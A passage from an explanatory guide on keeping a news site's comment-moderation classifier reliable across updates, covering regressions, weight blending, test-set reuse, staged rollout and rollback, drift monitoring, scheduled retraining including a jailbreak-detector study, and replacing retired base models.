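Researchers often call regressions "negative flips". *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them across text classification tasks, and later studies show that adding training data can also cause them. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues trained a small language model to sort banking requests into 77 categories. When they retrained it from scratch with 1,000 examples instead of 700, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.2%. The new model corrected about 256 errors on the 4,000 test requests, but it misclassified about 120 requests (3.0%) that the old model had classified correctly.

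Continuing from the old model's weights, instead of starting again, reduced regressions to 1.6%. The researchers then blended the weights of the old model and this new one:

blended weights = λ × old weights + (1 − λ) × new weights

Regressions fell to 0.8%, and accuracy was 85.5%. An operator can choose the blending weight λ on validation data without retraining, and the blended model takes no more compute to run. The new model must be trained starting from the old one, because a blend with a separately trained model was inaccurate. If the old version is a base model and the new one adds a LoRA adapter, blending means reducing the adapter's effect.

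A new base model can change many more decisions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but while 15.3% of the questions clearly improved, 12.7% clearly worsened. For 84% of these changed questions, the number of correct answers out of ten shifted by at least four. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the published counts conflict on whether 10% or 14% of questions got worse. Qwen got worse at law and Llama at physics, even though both improved overall.

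These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more regressions in updates that improved performance less, so a small overall gain doesn't indicate that an update caused few regressions.

An operator who could predict which decisions will regress would need to label fewer examples. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several signals on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all questions in one multiple-choice set, ranking by the new model's low confidence put a regression above a non-regression only 59 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82 to 85% among questions the old model had answered correctly, but an operator without labels doesn't know which questions those are.

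Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a set of 164 programming problems. Confidence scores therefore cannot replace a labelled regression test.

### How reusing a test set inflates scores

A test set becomes less reliable each time the site uses it to choose a version, because the winner's score is partly luck, as it is on validation comments. For example, 50 of the set's 500 comments might be so borderline that any version has an even chance of getting each one right. The best of 20 equally good versions would then score, on average, about 1.3 percentage points above its true accuracy.

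Repeated testing also makes false positives more likely with McNemar's test. If the site made 20 independent comparisons between equally accurate versions, the chance of at least one result above 3.84 would be 64%. To lower that chance to about 5%, the site would have to require a statistic of about 9.1, so the result of 7.7 would no longer be convincing.

The site can limit the problem by testing only versions it intends to release and telling editors only whether each one passed. It should also record every use of the test set and replace the set every few months with newly audited comments. It can move the old comments to the training or regression set. The new test set may be easier or harder, so the site has to run the current version on it too before comparing scores.

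### Releasing the new version

Before the new version makes any decisions, the site can run it in shadow mode, where both versions classify every live comment but only the old version's label takes effect. Shahidi and colleagues ran their AI judge of code changes this way at first. A shadow run produces the disagreements that reviewers need to label and reveals practical problems such as slow responses or answers in the wrong format. It can't show how people will react, because users never experience the new decisions.

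The next step is to use the new version's decisions for a small share of users, such as 5%. Randomly assigning users works better than assigning individual comments because it treats each person consistently and stops people from reposting a comment until the other version accepts it. The small share limits the harm a faulty version can do, but it also means problems take longer to detect. In a day's 5,000 comments, the old version would flag about 129 and the new one in the earlier example about 149, a difference that could be due to chance. After a week, the counts would be about 903 and 1,041, and the difference would be clear.

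The site should write down its rollback conditions before release, while nobody has a reason to defend the new version. It might restore the old version if:

- reviewers find that more than half of a sample of new flags are wrong
- the share of flagged comments is a fifth higher than in the silent run
- the new version misses any threat of violence in the regression set

Rollback works only if the site can restore everything that affected the old decisions, including the prompt, policy, threshold, weights or adapter, case library and exact base model. If it restored the old weights but kept the new threshold, it would be running a combination nobody had tested. The site should give each combination one version number and store that number with every decision. Labels need version numbers as well, because a label that was right under March's policy may be wrong under June's.

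Restoring the old version changes only future decisions. The site also has to find the comments that the faulty version handled, classify them again and put back those it wrongly removed.

### Detecting drift

A released classifier can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. The simplest warning sign is a change in how often it assigns each label. You and colleagues propose comparing two periods with a chi-squared test. If both contain the same number of comments, and A_i and B_i are the counts of label i in each, the statistic is:

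χ² = sum over labels of (A_i − B_i)² / (A_i + B_i)

At 100,000 comments a day, a rise from 2,580 to 2,730 flags gives a test statistic of 4.4, which is statistically significant. A heated football match could cause that rise, so the site should compare changes with its normal daily variation. This monitor also misses abuse in new slang, because the classifier passes those comments and the number of flags stays the same. You et al. suggest other checks, such as whether comments with the same label are becoming less alike, but report no measured results.

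Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested five kinds of monitor on a small toxicity classifier. The monitors tracked changes in general wording, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, its predicted toxicity and the share of comments that were toxic but missed. When any monitor passed its limit, the system updated the classifier with LoRA on 800 recent labelled comments. The researchers aimed for this mixture:

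- 35% toxic comments that the model was likely to miss
- 25% likely misses that involved identity groups
- 25% acceptable comments that the model was likely to flag
- 15% comments on which the model was least certain

They tested the system on later comments from Civil Comments, the news-comment dataset the classifier had learned from. They also moved a classifier from one dataset to another, DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The last column below is calculated from the published recall, accuracy and missed-comment figures.

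| Test | Toxic comments caught, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Acceptable comments flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5 → 87.8% | 81.5 → 83.3% | 21 → 21% |
| DynaHate | 71.1 → 85.2% | 55.7 → 60.1% | 63 → 71% |

The update clearly helped on Civil Comments, where the classifier caught more toxic comments without flagging more of the acceptable ones. On DynaHate, much of the higher recall came from flagging more comments of every kind. Flagging every comment would have given an accuracy of about 55% on that test, so 60% is poor.

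Xin and colleagues also report that their mixture caught more toxic comments than an update using 800 random examples balanced between the two labels. This comparison is doubtful because both updates should have used the same test, but the published figures for Civil Comments imply that half of the test comments were toxic when the targeted update was tested and a third when the random one was.

The general wording monitor never reached its limit on either dataset. On Civil Comments, the only alarms came from monitors that relied on human labels, which tracked identity attacks and missed toxic comments. Monitoring only unlabelled data would have missed that drift, so automatic alarms can't replace regular audits. Monitors can also raise false alarms. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor detected drift in all 100 test runs that contained it, but it also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without any.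 An alarm should therefore lead to a labelled audit before anyone retrains the classifier.

### Retraining on a schedule

An operator can also retrain regularly without waiting for an alarm. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used ten months of prompts from 2023 to study a classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

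They then retrained the detector every week, either on human labels for all the new prompts or on the detector's own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version caught. The two rows allow different false-positive rates, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Human labels at the start | False positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
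| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |

After a month of human labels, the detector could stay up to date by retraining on its own labels. After only one week of human labels, its own labels were less reliable. When it retrained monthly instead of weekly, it caught 95.6%, almost the same as without retraining.

When a jailbreak detector was retrained on its own labels, it did worse using only the prompts it was least certain about, which were the ones it was most likely to label wrongly. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 98.0% of jailbreaks before retraining, 99.8% after retraining on all its data, and 97.8% after retraining on only the most uncertain half. Choosing the most uncertain items often helps when people supply the labels.

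The news site should be cautious about copying this method. Part of the data came from repeatedly sampling popular prompts from one website, which probably made self-labelling easier. Piet and colleagues also assumed that the right label for a prompt never changes, so the method can't follow a new policy. It also can't correct a consistent mistake. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags quoted insults will label new ones as violations and train on those labels.

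### When corrections affect later corrections

A site can make a similar mistake by assuming that a flag is correct if the comment's author doesn't appeal. The news site wrongly flags 980 comments, and 294 of their authors appeal. If the site records all the remaining flags as confirmed violations, it adds 686 acceptable comments to the 1,600 real violations. Then 30% of the recorded violations are wrong, and the next version of the classifier learns from those labels.

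The classifier's label can also influence moderators who see it, so their agreement with it isn't independent evidence that it was right. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this problem because engineers who saw the judge's verdict might have abandoned code it had failed. Of the 43 code changes in their evaluation, 36 dated from before the verdict became part of the engineers' workflow. On those 36, the new prompt raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.05 to 0.44, so the old judge's influence can't explain the improvement. Having moderators review a random share of comments without seeing the classifier's label would protect the news site's measurements from this influence.

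Later fixes can undo earlier ones. For example, appeals in June might lead the site to allow quoted insults, and then reports of missed abuse in September might lead another editor to add a rule that flags any comment with the same words. To catch this, the site should add some test cases from every completed fix to its regression set, with the rule and policy version that justified each label. When the policy changes, reviewers relabel or remove the affected cases. If the same group of comments keeps switching between allowed and flagged, the policy is probably unclear, and more training won't fix that.

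Small losses can also add up. If the site allows each update to lose up to 1 point of recall compared with the previous version, ten updates could lose 10 points without any of them failing the test. The site should also compare every candidate with a fixed older version.

### Replacing the base model

An operator that uses a commercial model will eventually have to replace it, because providers retire old models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code changes that moved software away from retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model's shutdown date. Some of the software may no longer have been in use, since only 40% of the late changes in a hand-checked sample were clearly repairs to a live service.

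Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and about 89% of moves away from them were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for one interface, and about 13% of moves away from it were late. That change also required developers to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test. In about 8% of the genuine moves, the software had failed without an obvious error. One program, for instance, identified every dog as a golden retriever. A moderation system could fail in the same way by accepting every comment when the model doesn't respond. The site should test for this and send comments to human reviewers if the model is unavailable.

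A new model usually needs a new prompt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has to replace the model behind its products roughly every 12 months. Its engineers try to judge each candidate with a prompt that suits it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends running a set of tests on the new model, rewriting the prompts that fail, and repeating until all pass, then running the regression tests. Tursio, the company behind this procedure, took a couple of months for its first migration and says the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks.

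Fine-tuned systems need more work when the model is replaced because the old adapter doesn't fit the new model. In Kim's data, the median change added 693 lines of code for fine-tuned applications and 6 for those that used only prompts, although just 62 of the changes involved fine-tuning.

The parts that depend on a model also need updating when that model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that use another model's embeddings as input. The classifiers failed when the embeddings shifted by only 1 to 2%, and their confidence no longer showed which decisions to trust. A site that changes its embedding model should recompute the embeddings in its case library and reset the similarity thresholds. If it changes the classifier's base model, it has to refit any probes and recalibrate the scores.

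All of this may take longer than a 60-day notice allows, so the site should keep its test sets ready. It should also save the old model's answers to them before the shutdown date, because after that the site can no longer roll back to the old model or run it on the same comments as the new one.
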